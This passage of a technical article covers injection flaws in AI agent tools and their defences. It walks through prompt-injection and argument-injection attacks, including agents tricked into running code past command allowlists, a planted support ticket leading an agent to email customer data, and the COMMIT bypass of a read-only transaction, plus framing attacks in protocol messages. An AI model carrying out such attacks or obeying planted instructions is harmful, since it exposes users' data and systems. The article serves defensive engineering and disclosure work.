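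In October 2025, *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents*, by the security company Trail of Bits, described attacks on three popular agent products. The company could not name them because it was still working with their makers. All three products ran some commands automatically and asked for the user's approval before running others. In each, a single prompt could make the agent run code of the researchers' choosing through a command that needed no approval. The researchers typed their prompts directly, but they report that the same text works when an agent finds it in a code comment, a repository or a log. The code assistant could find such text whenever it opens an issue.

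The simplest protection in these products was a list of permitted program names. The check looks only at the first word of a command, so if `git` or `grep` is on the list, any command starting with that word is allowed. One agent's broad list included `go test`, which runs a Go project's unit tests. That command has an `-exec` option, which names a program to run the tests with. The researchers used it to start a shell and a download program, neither of which was on the list. Even without that option, an agent that may edit and run unit tests can run anything, because unit tests are programs. LiteLLM's list also allows an agent to run anything, because it permits `python` and `node`.

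Another agent had a shorter list of allowed commands and a filter on their options. Its developers had blocked well-known dangerous options, such as the one that makes `find` run a program, and the agent could not create a file without approval. However, `git show` and ripgrep were on the list with no restrictions on their options. The researchers used one option of `git show` to write a file and another to set its contents, then had ripgrep run a program on that file. They wrote the contents in a hexadecimal notation that Git decodes, so a filter looking for suspicious words would probably have found none.

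A filter that lists forbidden options has to include every dangerous option in every permitted program, in every form the program accepts. Git's manual describes several such forms. Many commands accept a shortened option as long as it is unambiguous, so `git commit --amen` works as `--amend`. Users can also combine short options into one word, and can attach a value to its option or write it separately. Later versions of Git may add options after the developer has written the filter.

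The commit *fix(security): expand git argument sanitization* expanded a list of rejected git options to include those that set the pager, the editor or a configuration value. It also applied the filter to `git_add` and to the file names in `git_diff`; previously, only `git_checkout` had used it. The rule for `-c`, which sets a configuration value, had to match the whole word because a looser rule would have blocked the harmless `--cached`.

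Permitting only listed options is safer than blocking listed ones, because the filter then also refuses any option that a new version of the program introduces. The filter still needs a correct record of which options take a value. If it wrongly treats an option as taking one, it skips the next word, which the program may read as another option.

A dedicated handler avoids most of this work. The model never writes options. It supplies a few named values, and the handler checks their types and builds the argument vector. A handler for the running example could look like this, with `PROJECT` as the absolute path of the source code:

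```python
def search_code(pattern, folder, context=0, ignore_case=False):
    if type(context) is not int or not 0 <= context <= 10:
        raise ValueError("context must be a whole number from 0 to 10")
    path = (PROJECT / folder).resolve()
    if not path.is_relative_to(PROJECT):
        raise ValueError("folder must be inside the project")

    args = ["grep", "-rF", f"--context={context}"]
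    if ignore_case is True:
        args.append("--ignore-case")
    return subprocess.run(args + ["--", pattern, str(path)],
                          capture_output=True)
```

The model can set the number of context lines shown around each match, but only within a small range, and the handler attaches the number to the option with an equals sign. `ignore_case` can add only one option, whose name the developer has written. The handler turns the folder into an absolute path, which on Unix always begins with a slash and so can't be read as an option, and rejects it if it lies outside the project. The pattern can still be any text, but the separator stops `grep` from reading it as an option. `grep` splits the pattern at line breaks and searches for each line separately, so a two-line snippet will match more than intended, but this doesn't enable any more options.

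A handler without the separator is no safer than a direct call. Trail of Bits' third agent had a handler for `fd`, a program that finds files by name, and it appended the search expression and the folder directly to the command. The researchers had the agent create a file, then asked it to search for a string that `fd` treats as an option to run a program on every file it finds. The model treated this as an ordinary search. Adding the separator to the argument vector would have stopped the attack.

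Trail of Bits ranks a sandbox, which keeps the agent's commands from reaching the rest of the machine, as the best remedy, followed by a handler with the separator. The company calls lists of safe commands without a sandbox fundamentally flawed and recommends cutting them drastically unless they are used with a handler. It bases this ranking on its audit experience. The three products were selected because the attacks worked, so they show that each of the three designs can fail in a finished product, but not how common the flaw is.

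Most builders should probably write the handlers first, even though the sandbox ranks higher, because a sandbox only limits the damage a wrong command can do. Inside it, a search for `-v` still returns the wrong lines, and an attacker can still alter the project's own files. However, each tool needs its own handler, and the model can't use an option that nobody anticipated, even when it would be the right one for the task.

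### Argument injection in Git servers

The reference Git server for MCP, `mcp-server-git`, had a handler of this kind with the same gap. Its `git_diff` tool takes a value called `target`, the branch or commit to compare with. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* reproduces the old code, which passed `target` straight to Git's command line. Git has an `--output` option that writes the comparison to a file. An attacker who influenced what the agent read could get it to send that option as the `target`, making Git overwrite a file. The comparison was usually empty, which left the file empty too.

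MITRE's *mcp-server-git argument injection* (2025) catalogues the flaw as CVE-2025-68144, with a severity of 6.3 out of 10. In the repaired code, shown on Glama's *git_diff* page, the server first rejects any `target` that begins with a hyphen, even if the repository contains a branch with that name. It then checks whether the value refers to an existing commit or branch, and stops if it doesn't. These checks suit branch names better than search patterns, because a developer can list what a valid `target` may be, and hardly anyone needs a branch that starts with a hyphen.

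Cyata reported the argument injection on 6 July 2025, and the fix followed on 17 December. MITRE's record, which predates the release, lists 2025.12.17 as the fixed version. Cyata and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1622* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, both list 2025.12.18, which is the version to look for.

Another flaw in the same server did not involve options. Its `git_add` tool, which marks files for the next commit, accepted paths to files outside the repository until version 2026.1.14, according to GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp-Server-Git package*. An agent could have added a private key from elsewhere on the machine and later published it. In a proposed fix, olaservo (2026) traced the flaw to a library function that adds files without running `git` and lacks the check that `git` performs.

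This is a common drawback of avoiding the command line. A library such as libgit2 has no argument list, so a leading hyphen cannot inject an option. But its developers must keep up with every safety fix in Git, as *end of options* acknowledges. A commenter on olaservo's proposal suggested calling `git` instead, which would restore the missing check but also make a separator necessary again.

In September 2026 the flaw from `git_diff` turned up in an unrelated Git server, cyanheads' `git-mcp-server`. OSV's *CVE-2026-85626* (2026) describes how its tools for logs, comparisons and single commits did not check for a leading hyphen, so `--output` could again write files outside the repository. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-85626* (2026) lists versions up to 2.15.3 as affected. The flaw scored 8.7, partly because its assessors assumed that an attack needs no user action, whereas the score for the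 reference server assumes some. A public advisory had named the option and the fix nine months earlier. Code without the check works normally until a value starts with a hyphen, so everyday use would not have alerted the developers.

### When the model writes the whole command

Instead of a specific tool like `search_code`, some agents have a general tool that takes a command line written entirely by the model. Quoting doesn't help here, because there is no fixed, developer-written command to insert a quoted value into. The model may add a semicolon because the task needs two commands or because it followed an instruction in the bug report, and the resulting line can be identical in both cases. The software around the model therefore has to check the finished command or limit what the command can do.

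A common way to decide whether an agent may run a command is to compare the start of the command line with a list of allowed prefixes, such as `git log`. The rest of the line goes unchecked, so it could contain a semicolon followed by another command, or overwrite a file using `>` or Git's `--output` option. The same check blocks `git -C src log`, which only runs `git log` in the `src` folder.

A regular expression can cover the whole line, but it matches sequences of characters, and what a character means to a shell depends on what surrounds it:

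```
grep -F "a;b" src
grep -F a;b src
grep -F "$(cat name.txt)" src
```

The semicolon is part of the search pattern when it is inside the quotes, but without them it ends the search, and the shell tries to start a program called `b`. A regular expression that forbids semicolons therefore rejects the harmless quoted search. If the developer changes it to ignore quoted text, it misses `cat` in the last line, which the shell runs despite the quotes. A command inside such parentheses can contain its own quotes, with another command inside them, and so on to any depth. A regular expression in the strict sense cannot match nesting of unlimited depth. Some libraries have extensions that can, but a developer who uses them for this is writing a shell parser in a notation that few colleagues could review.

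A real parser builds a tree of the whole line, by the same rules as the shell that will run it. The checker then has to do at least the following:

- examine every command in the tree, including those inside substitutions, loops and functions;
- examine redirections, since `>` can overwrite a file without any second command;
- examine variable assignments in front of a command, because programs such as Git take the names of helper programs from environment variables;
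- refuse any word whose value it cannot know in advance, since a variable may turn into an option or a program name when the line runs.

Parsing the shell command gives the checker only the argument vectors, which solves none of the problems with options. Some programs also take another command as their arguments. `env` and `xargs` exist for this purpose, and `find` has an option for it. The shell's grammar treats the inner command as ordinary words, so the checker needs a separate rule for each such program.

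Checking is much easier if the checker accepts only simple commands, without pipes, substitutions or redirections, and then starts the program itself from the argument list it has checked. No shell reads the command afterwards, so none can interpret it differently from the checker. Most of the agents that Trail of Bits tested already ran commands without a shell, which made semicolons and substitutions useless to an attacker, who had to use program options instead. But the model then can't use pipes or loops, which are much of the reason for giving it a command line. If it needs them, the developer has to assume that the checker will sometimes allow a harmful command, and confine the process so that the command can reach only the files and network addresses that the task requires.

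## Passing values to a database

A program can send a database the query and the values separately, whereas `grep` relies on a leading hyphen to distinguish options from values.

Suppose the code assistant also has a tool, `find_reports(title)`, that looks in the project's bug database for earlier reports with the same title. Its developer could write the query in three ways, shown here for SQLite, a small database that runs inside the program that uses it:

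```python
# Concatenation: the title becomes part of the query text
db.execute("SELECT id, status FROM reports WHERE title = '" + title + "'")

# Escaping: the same text, with each single quote doubled first
db.execute("SELECT id, status FROM reports WHERE title = '"
           + title.replace("'", "''") + "'")

# Parameter: the title travels separately
db.execute("SELECT id, status FROM reports WHERE title = ?", (title,))
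```

If the title is `can't parse date`, the first version fails with a syntax error, for the same reason as in the shell. An attacker would make the text after the apostrophe valid SQL.

Doubling each apostrophe works in SQLite, which reads a doubled quote inside a string as one apostrophe. The same code is unsafe in MySQL, which by default also treats a backslash as an escape character. If a value has a backslash before an apostrophe, the backslash escapes the first of the two quotes and the second ends the string. An escaping function therefore has to match the database and its settings, and it still doesn't protect numbers inserted without quotes.

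The third version is a parameterised query. It runs in this order:

1. The driver, the library that connects the program to the database, passes on the query text, with a question mark in place of the title.
2. The database parses the text and checks that the table and columns exist. In the parse tree, the question mark is a leaf that can hold exactly one value.
3. The driver hands over the title separately, which is called binding. SQLite receives it through a function call. PostgreSQL, a database that runs as a separate server, receives it in a later message with its length in front, so no character has to mark where it ends.
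4. The database puts the title in the leaf and runs the query.

The database parses the query before it receives the title, so it treats an apostrophe or semicolon in the title as an ordinary character to compare. The value always fills one syntactic unit, as Su and Wassermann's definition requires, so no separate check is needed.

Some drivers only emulate parameter binding. psycopg2, a widely used Python driver for PostgreSQL, escapes the values itself and sends the query and values as a single string, so its safety depends on its escaping code. Characters in a bound value can also have special meaning after the query is parsed. If the query uses `LIKE` to match part of a title, a percent sign in the value acts as a wildcard. And if one program stores a title safely but another later concatenates it into a query, an apostrophe in the title is dangerous again.

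### Table names, columns and sort order

The database needs table and column names in step 2, before it has any values, so a parameter cannot carry them. A question mark in place of a table name causes a syntax error. A sort column is easier to get wrong, because `ORDER BY ?` is valid SQL. The database sorts every row by the same constant, so the results come back in no particular order.

Sort directions and other keywords cannot be parameters either. The remedy is to let the model choose from a fixed list:

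```python
SORT = {"newest": "created DESC", "oldest": "created ASC", "title": "title ASC"}

db.execute("SELECT id, title FROM reports WHERE status = ? ORDER BY "
           + SORT[sort] + " LIMIT 50", (status,))
```

This is concatenation, but the developer wrote every string that can end up in the query. The model's word only selects one of those strings, and an unknown word raises an error. The tool's schema can list the permitted words for the model to choose from.

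A tool that describes any table in the database has no such list in advance. It can use a parameterised query to look up the requested name in the database's catalogue, and continue only with a name that the catalogue returns. SQLite makes this easier because its `pragma_table_info` function accepts the table name as a bound value, which the older `PRAGMA table_info` command does not. The reference SQLite server for MCP, which Anthropic wrote as a demonstration, inserts the table name directly into its SQL, according to Navigator's unsigned article *MCP database servers’ “read-only mode” is a string check*.

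### From SQL injection to prompt injection in the SQLite server

In *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent* (2025), Trend Micro reports that this server concatenated unchecked input into SQL and ran the result. It illustrates the danger with an invented support desk, where customers submit tickets through a web form and an agent later works through every ticket with the status "open".

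In the example, an attacker writes SQL in the body of a ticket. The SQL completes the ticket that the desk was about to store and creates a second one, already marked "open", whose text is an instruction for the model. Any check for planted instructions that covers only "pending" tickets misses it. The agent reads the instruction and emails a file of customer data to the attacker. The command injection therefore delivers the prompt injection. If the desk had passed the attacker's text as a parameter, the database would have stored all of it as the body of a single ticket, and the attacker could not have chosen the ticket's status.

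Trend Micro offers a quick patch that accepts a list of values alongside the query and rejects any query containing a semicolon. The caller still writes the whole query, so the patch helps only if the caller puts the untrusted values in the list. The semicolon check adds little, because Python's SQLite driver already allows only one statement per `execute` call, and a single `INSERT` statement can add several rows without a semicolon. The check also blocks harmless queries that have a semicolon inside quotes.

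### Why the read-only transaction failed

Anthropic's reference PostgreSQL server had a tool that ran any query the agent wrote, but was supposed to allow only reading. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) reproduces the code, which did the following:

1. It took a connection from a pool of open connections that the tool calls share.
2. It sent `BEGIN TRANSACTION READ ONLY`. From then until the end of the transaction, PostgreSQL refuses to change any tables.
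3. It sent the agent's query.
4. It sent `ROLLBACK` to end the transaction, and returned the connection to the pool.

The flaw was in step 3. The server's Node.js driver accepts stacked statements, which are several statements in one string, separated by semicolons. If the first one is `COMMIT`, it ends the transaction, and PostgreSQL runs the rest without the read-only restriction. By step 4 there is nothing left to roll back. The transaction was a boundary that the text inside it could close, like the quotes around the title in the first example.

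The fix sends the agent's text as a prepared statement. Prepared statements normally carry parameters, and this one has none, but PostgreSQL allows only one SQL command in each. An agent can still send `COMMIT` by itself, but it can't add another command after it in the same call.

The fixed server also closes the connection after every call. Datadog had found that an attacker could end the transaction and then set the connection's time limit to one millisecond, so other users' queries on that connection would fail until the pool discarded it. A database account with few privileges would have prevented the deletion of tables but not this attack, because any account may change its own time limit. The drawback of closing connections is that each call must wait for a new one to open.

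Both reference servers are best avoided today. Anthropic archived them on 29 May 2025. Anthropic told Trend Micro that the SQLite flaw was out of scope because the server was an archived demonstration, and no patch is planned. The PostgreSQL fix reached the source code but not the published package. In August 2025, Datadog Security Labs reported that version 0.6.2 of the package was still vulnerable and had about 21,000 downloads a week. A fork by Zed Industries has included the fix since version 0.1.4. According to the archive's notice, copied on Glama's *MCP-Brave-Search* page, the servers are no longer maintained and carry no security guarantees.

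Trend Micro also counted more than 5,000 forks of the SQLite server's repository, but this is a poor guide to how many vulnerable servers are running. The repository also contained other servers, and many people fork code without using it.

### When the model writes the whole query

Parameters don't help when the model writes the whole query, just as quoting doesn't help when it writes the whole shell command. A tool like `find_reports` avoids this problem by fixing the query in advance. An assistant that must answer any question about a company's sales can't have a separate tool for each question, so its builder has to limit what the model's queries can do.

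Many servers try to block unsafe queries by inspecting their text, but these checks keep failing. OSV's *CVE-2025-59333* describes a server whose read-only mode tested whether the query began with `SELECT`, although its driver accepted several statements in one query. Akamai found a similar test in a server for the Apache Pinot database. StarTree, the company behind that server, added a login option but left the flaw in the code.

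ProxySQL, a program that sits between applications and their databases, also searched the query for forbidden words. According to OSV's advisory *ProxySQL MCP run_sql_readonly executes side-effecting MySQL multi-statements despite read-only contract*, this failed too because the list of words omitted some commands that make changes, and after the check ProxySQL sent the entire string over a connection that accepted several statements at once.

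Allowing one statement per call would have stopped these attacks, but a single statement can also do harm. In September 2026, AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) disclosed a gap in the list of forbidden inputs in its PostgreSQL server for MCP. According to HOL's *CVE-2026-85787*, the list omitted `set_config`, an ordinary function that changes a connection's settings from inside a `SELECT`. Five days later, AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) described a worse gap, which let a form of the `COPY` command start a program on the database's machine. Version 1.1.7 fixes both.

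Parsing a query is better than searching it for keywords, but the checker still needs a complete list of dangerous functions. Forkast reports a bypass in Postgres MCP Pro, a server with a restricted mode, and recommends monitoring for file-reading functions in a query's `FROM` clause, where a table name normally goes.

### Limits that the database enforces

AWS calls a database role with minimal privileges the strongest control, because it applies to whatever SQL reaches the database. A role is a named account with its own permissions. For the bug database, moved to PostgreSQL, an administrator could create one like this:

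```sql
CREATE VIEW agent_reports WITH (security_barrier) AS
  SELECT id, title, status, created FROM reports
  WHERE project = 'dates';

CREATE ROLE agent LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT ON agent_reports TO agent;
ALTER ROLE agent SET statement_timeout = '5s';
```

A view is a stored query that other queries can use like a table. This one leaves out other projects' rows and the columns that hold reporters' email addresses. PostgreSQL reads the underlying table with the rights of the view's owner, so `agent` needs no access to `reports` itself. The `security_barrier` option makes PostgreSQL apply the view's filter before it passes rows to any function in the query that might leak them.

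AWS warns against connecting as a superuser, who can read stored credentials, end other people's sessions and bypass row-level access rules. It also recommends making transactions read-only for the whole role. In PostgreSQL that setting is only a default, which the role can change, so withholding write permissions is more reliable. The role can also change the time limit, including the stored default for its later connections. For each call, the server should therefore open a new connection, set the limit itself and then send the model's query as a single statement.

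If all users share one account, the database can't identify which user a query is for. A row filter that reads the user's ID from a connection setting doesn't solve this, because a query written by the model can change the setting with `set_config`. A separate database role for each user is safer but takes more administration.

The server should limit results by stopping after a fixed number of rows, not by wrapping the model's query in an outer query with a `LIMIT`. A closing bracket in the model's text could end the inner query early. A row limit does little to reduce the database's workload, since a query can compare millions of rows and return one number. *Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a query in LAMBDA, an open-source data analysis agent, that combined every row of a 13.8-million-row table with every row of another. LAMBDA could not cancel a running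 query and stopped responding for 30 minutes. The time limit therefore has to cancel the query in the database as well as the server's wait for an answer.

None of these limits stops a user from combining permitted answers. Wang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for the total tax in all regions and then for the total without the North. If the North has a single taxpayer, the difference between the totals is that person's tax.

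### How often prompt-to-SQL attacks succeed

The first measurements come from Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023), in *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*. They built a job-advertising site with a chatbot that used GPT-3.5 and LangChain, a framework for connecting models to other software. The chatbot's account had full permissions on the database. They ran each attack 30 times.

With LangChain's standard prompt, the chatbot deleted tables or revealed other users' details every time someone asked. Two reworded attacks still worked in every run after the prompt was extended with instructions that forbade changing the data or accessing other users' records. One included a fake record of an earlier, successful deletion, and in the other the attacker claimed to be a different user.

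Attackers could also plant text in a job advertisement and wait for someone else to ask about jobs. One such text made the chatbot answer that there were no jobs. It worked every time on the simple chatbot, which ran one query per question, and 60% of the time on an agent that could run several. Another text made the agent change a user's email address before answering the original question, and it worked every time. Of the five models that could run both kinds of chatbot reliably, only GPT-4 resisted the email attack.

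Pedro and colleagues repeated the attacks on a bookshop application with four defences:

| Defence | Attacks stopped | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| Database role that can only read | All attempts to change data, direct or planted | Negligible |
| Rewriting queries to cover only the user's own rows | Reading other users' data | 1.87 ms on average |
| Putting the user's data in the prompt beforehand | Reading other users' data | 0.7 ms on average |
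| Second model that inspects query results | Both planted attacks | About 0.4 seconds |

Query rewriting needs its own SQL parser, which has to parse queries the same way the database does. A view applies the same restriction without a separate parser. Only the second model stopped the false answer about jobs, because the query behind that answer was legitimate and the harm came from the text it returned. Nobody adapted the attacks to the defences, which matters most for the second model, since an attacker can try to mislead it too.

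Wang and colleagues tested newer models by planting SQL in table cells and column comments to see whether an agent would copy it into its next query. They ran five attack templates on each of five databases, for 25 attacks in total, and counted any unauthorised effect as a success. In the open-source agent DB-GPT, the attacks succeeded 48% of the time with GPT-5.2, 44% (one fewer attack) with Sonnet 4.6, and 24% with both Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2.

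In May 2026 tests of two commercial services, the same technique succeeded in 24% of attempts on Google's BigQuery agent and in none on Databricks Genie Code, which often cited a security or product policy when it refused a hijacking attempt. Databricks did worse on expensive queries, where 24% of attacks used more than five times the normal resources. The open-source agents ran on SQLite, which has no roles, so their results show how often the agents failed when the database enforced no permissions.

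## Keeping one protocol message from becoming two

PostgreSQL receives a bound value with its length in front, so no character inside the value can end it. Most messages an agent sends lack this protection. A pipe or network connection carries a continuous stream of bytes, so the receiver needs a rule, called framing, to decide where each message ends. A protocol can end each message with a delimiter, usually a line break, or state each message's length in advance.

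### Ending each message with a line break

Over STDIO, an MCP client and server exchange JSON messages, one per line. The current rule, in Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026), is that messages are "delimited by newlines, and MUST NOT contain embedded newlines". The specification recommends the same framing for other byte streams, such as TCP connections.

Suppose the model searches for a two-line snippet whose lines are just `a` and `b`. In hexadecimal notation, the line break between them is the byte 0A. A client that builds its message by joining strings writes that byte unchanged. A JSON library writes a backslash and the letter *n* instead, which are the bytes 5C and 6E:

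```
Joined strings:  22 61 0A 62 22
JSON encoding:   22 61 5C 6E 62 22
```

The server splits the stream at every 0A before it parses any JSON. If the client builds the message by joining strings, the server gets one line that stops in the middle of the pattern and another that starts with `b`. Neither is valid JSON, so the search fails. Because this client doesn't escape quotation marks either, an attacker who writes the pattern can also put a complete message on its own line, and the server then receives a tool call that the model never made. With JSON encoding, the message contains no 0A, and the parser restores the line break only after the server has found the end of the message.

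The JSON standard requires encoders to escape quotation marks, backslashes and all control characters from 00 to 1F (quoted in Collier, 2023, *RFC Errata*). Even an established encoder can get this wrong. The developer of SQLite's JSON functions explains in a bug report (SQLite, 2016) that he had thought only quotation marks and backslashes had to be escaped. A line break could split a message from such an encoder, but an attacker couldn't forge a request, because JSON needs unescaped quotation marks around every field name and the encoder would have escaped the attacker's.

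Valid JSON can also break the rule. Many libraries have a setting that spreads a message over several indented lines to make it easier to read, and a server would treat each of those lines as a separate message.

Stray output causes a similar problem. An MCP server must write only protocol messages to its standard output, but any program it starts inherits that output by default. The call `subprocess.run(["grep", "-rF", pattern, folder])` therefore sends its search results into the client's message stream. `grep -r` normally puts a file name before each match, so its lines are not valid JSON, but a program that prints files unchanged could copy a forged response from a file into the stream. The client matches responses to requests by `id`, which an attacker can often guess because many clients count upwards. The `search_code` handler keeps `grep`'s output out of the stream with `capture_output=True`.

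The receiver should look for the newline byte, 0A, in the raw bytes before it decodes them into characters. MCP messages must use UTF-8, according to Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), and in UTF-8 the byte 0A never occurs inside another character. In UTF-16 it can, as in the Maltese letter Ċ, which is encoded as 01 0A. Splitting after decoding can break one message into two, because some functions split at characters that the protocol doesn't treat as line breaks. Python's `splitlines`, for example, also splits at a Unicode line separator, which JSON allows inside a string.

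### Stating the length in advance

According to a comment in Two Neutron Stars' *laburnum 1.17.0*, the Language Server Protocol, which connects code editors to language tools, puts a `Content-Length` header before each message. The receiver reads the number of bytes given in the header without examining them, so a message can contain any byte, including a newline (0A), and the framing needs no escaping.

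This works only if both sides count the same thing. Suppose the sender counts characters, the receiver counts bytes, and the message is `{"q":"café"}`. It has 12 characters, but UTF-8 writes *é* as two bytes, C3 A9, so it has 13 bytes. The sender announces a length of 12, and the receiver stops at the bar:

```
7B 22 71 22 3A 22 63 61 66 C3 A9 22 | 7D
```

The message arrives without its closing brace (7D), which the receiver reads as the first byte of the next header. Each additional *é* leaves one more byte after the cut, so an attacker who includes enough accented letters can choose the text that falls there. A receiver that continues after the damaged message may then read that text as the start of a new message.

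The sender should encode the message first and then count the bytes, which in Python is `len(text.encode("utf-8"))`. Tests with plain English text won't reveal the mistake of counting characters instead. Even tests with accented letters can miss it if they use Python's JSON library, which by default writes *é* as `\u00e9`, which has six characters and six bytes. The error then appears only when someone turns that setting off.

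If a length is wrong, the receiver can't tell where the next message starts and should close the connection. With line breaks, it can discard the bad line and continue from the next one. Line breaks are the simpler choice for JSON over a pipe, since correct encoding already keeps them out of the message. Lengths are better for files and other binary data. HTTP/1.1 uses line breaks to separate the headers and usually a length to mark where the body ends.

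### HTTP headers and addresses

In HTTP/1.1, each header ends with a carriage return and a line feed (0D 0A), and an empty line ends the headers. If a client puts untrusted text in a header without checking it, a line break in the text can add another header, and an empty line can end the headers early. MITRE lists this weakness separately as *CWE-113*.

A check has to cover the carriage return (0D) and the line feed (0A) separately, not just as a pair. *RFC 9112*, the HTTP/1.1 standard by Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, allows receivers to accept a line feed alone as the end of a line. While it was still a draft, Benfield found that Safari, Chrome and Opera also ended the header at a carriage return alone. The standard forbids senders to write a carriage return alone outside the message body.

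MCP has its own reason for care here, because its HTTP transport can copy tool arguments into headers so that network equipment can route a request without parsing the JSON. If the schema of `search_code` asked for this, the two-line pattern would travel as:

```
Mcp-Param-Pattern: =?base64?YQpi?=
```

Base64 represents any bytes using only letters, digits and a few safe symbols. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* requires clients to Base64-encode values that contain control characters or non-ASCII characters, or that begin or end with white space. Markers surround the encoded text, and a plain search term could already look like a marked value, so clients must encode any such value too. Su and Wassermann suggested a similar precaution for the markers in their SQL checker.

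The server must decode the header and reject the request if the result differs from the argument in the JSON body. Otherwise, a gateway could apply its rules to one value while the server acted on another. Gateways must also decode the header before comparing it with their rules. In an example from the Agentic AI Foundation, a rule for the region São Paulo silently fails to match because the *ã* makes the client encode the name.

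*HTTP Standardization*, the Model Context Protocol proposal behind these rules, considered encoding every header value. That would have removed the ambiguity but made ordinary region names unreadable to the network equipment that the headers were for. The header's name needs a separate check because it comes from the tool server's schema, and a hostile server could put a line break in it. Clients must drop any tool with such a header name from their list.

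Developers can easily apply these rules to some headers and miss others. In a proposed change to MCP's Python SDK, vidigoat (2026) first added the tool's name as a header without encoding it, then added the encoding in a later update.

URLs need percent-encoding, which turns the line-break bytes 0D and 0A into `%0D` and `%0A`. A June 2026 advisory in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* describes how Hackney, an HTTP client library for Erlang, skipped this step and copied the URL's query string directly into the first line of the request. A line break in the query string could therefore add headers or a second request. An agent that follows links from untrusted pages lets attackers choose that query string.

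A server is at risk when it returns part of a request in a response header, for example in a redirect. Many developers search requests for `%0D` and `%0A`, but Fielding and colleagues point out that the application may later decode the text in some other way. They recommend letting only the server's core protocol library write line breaks between headers, and making applications set headers through functions that check the values.

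HTTP/2 puts a length before each header value, so a line break can't end the value. According to a message in The Mail Archive, the HTTP/2 standard still bans carriage returns, line feeds and zero bytes in values. The ban matters when a proxy translates the request into HTTP/1.1, where a line break is a delimiter.

### Email commands and headers

A program sends email by writing a series of commands, each on its own line. It gives its name, then the sender, then each recipient in a separate command, and finally the message. The message has headers, such as the subject, and ends with a line that contains only a full stop.

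Nodemailer is a Node.js email library that an agent's email tool could easily depend on. It checked the sender's and recipients' addresses for line breaks, but Docker's *GHSA-c7w3-x93f-qmm8* shows that it appended the message size to the sender command unchecked. A line break in the size could start a new command and add a hidden recipient. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-82854* (2026) lists versions before 8.0.4 as affected and notes that Nodemailer includes a size only if the application supplies one. The flaw would therefore have exposed a tool that let the model fill in Nodemailer's whole settings object, but not one that accepted only recipients, a subject and message text.

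Nodemailer 8.0.5 fixed the same mistake in the name the program gives at the start of the connection, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-82853* (2026). In June, GitLab's *GHSA-268h-hp4c-crq3* (2026) reported the mistake again in the comments of mailing-list headers, which bypassed Nodemailer's normal check because it prepared them separately. Each time, the library had a suitable check, but one path to the connection skipped it. A check in the function that writes the finished line would have covered all three fields.

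Vulners' *CVE-2026-34975* reports that Plunk, an open-source email platform, had the problem in the sender's name, the subject, custom headers and attachment file names until version 0.8.0. Attachment names are easy to overlook, because an agent may take them from files that a stranger sent.

None of these fields has a legitimate use for a line break, so the program should reject any value that contains one and report an error. Email headers complicate the check because a long header may continue on the next line if that line begins with white space. Libraries insert these breaks themselves, so they need to check a value before wrapping it or verify the wrapping afterwards. Python's email module failed to do this in one case. After the fix for Mend's *CVE-2026-1299* (2026), it rejects headers with incorrect line breaks instead of sending them.

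An email body can contain line breaks, but a line with only a full stop is dangerous because it marks the end of the message. To prevent this, the sender adds a second full stop to any line that starts with one, and the receiver removes it. Email libraries do this automatically, but code that writes directly to the connection has to do it itself.

### Server-sent events

Server-sent events is a text format for sending updates over an open HTTP response. MCP servers can use it to report progress before the final result. Each event consists of lines such as `event: message` and `data: ...`, and ends with an empty line. A line break can be a carriage return, a line feed, or a carriage return followed by a line feed.

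In March 2026, Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-33128* (2026) described a flaw in h3, a small HTTP framework for JavaScript. h3 didn't sanitise line breaks when it wrote an event's name, identifier, data and comments, so someone who controlled any of these fields could send forged events to connected clients. Versions 1.15.6 and 2.0.1-rc.15 fix the flaw. The advisory doesn't mention agents, but a JavaScript agent that streams its answers to a browser needs similar code.

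Other developers then found the same weakness in their own libraries. In eventsource-encoder, it turned up during a review of the code in light of an earlier advisory for another package. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-44214* (2026), the library did not check the name and identifier until version 1.0.2. The workaround in GCVE's *GHSA-m9g3-3g99-mhpx* (2026) is to raise an error if either contains a carriage return or a line feed. According to Vulners' *EEF-CVE-2026-43968*, cowlib, a library for Erlang web servers, blocked line feeds but not lone carriage returns.

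Event names and identifiers have to fit on one line, so it is right to reject any that contain a carriage return or line feed. The data can be encoded by writing a separate `data:` line for each line of text, which the receiver joins again with line feeds. This changes any carriage returns into line feeds. MCP avoids this loss because its data is JSON, and JSON encoding has already replaced both characters with escape sequences.

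### Log lines and terminals

A log usually has one entry per line. In MITRE's example, a program logs a user's street address without checking it, so an address with a line break can create a false entry. The Ruby library Rack had this flaw in how it logged the value of a request header until versions 2.2.12, 3.0.13 and 3.1.11, according to GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*. In an agent's log, a forged entry could falsely show that the user approved a tool call. The program should encode the value rather than reject it, since investigators need to know what the attacker sent. The simplest way is to write each entry as a JSON object on one line.

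Terminals have their own delimiters. The escape character (1B) begins a control sequence, which can move the cursor, erase text or change its colour, and a carriage return moves the cursor back to the start of the line, so later text overwrites what was there. An attacker could use these to hide part of a command shown to a developer for approval. JSON encoding protects the text only until the program decodes it for display. The display code should therefore print control characters in a visible form, such as `\x1b`, except for the line breaks and tabs it needs.

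### Encode or reject

The sender should encode a character if the format gives the receiver a way to restore it. Otherwise, it should reject the value.

| Format | Field at risk | What ends it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON, one message per line | Any string | Line feed | Encode as `\n` |
| MCP's HTTP headers | Tool name, copied arguments | Carriage return, line feed | Encode in Base64 |
| Other HTTP headers | Any value from outside | Carriage return, line feed | Reject, unless that header defines an encoding |
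| Address in an HTTP request | Path and query | Space, carriage return, line feed | Percent-encode |
| Email commands | Addresses, program's name, size | Carriage return, line feed | Reject |
| Email headers | Subject, sender's name, file names | Carriage return, line feed | Reject |
| Server-sent events | Event name, identifier | Carriage return, line feed | Reject |
| Server-sent events | Data | Carriage return, line feed | Encode as several `data:` lines |
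| Log | Any logged value | Line feed, sometimes carriage return | Encode |
| Terminal | Any displayed text | Escape character, carriage return | Encode in visible form |

Deleting the forbidden characters looks like a convenient third option, because the program never has to report an error. It can fail if the code deletes a sequence and goes through the text only once. Suppose it removes the pair 0D 0A:

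```
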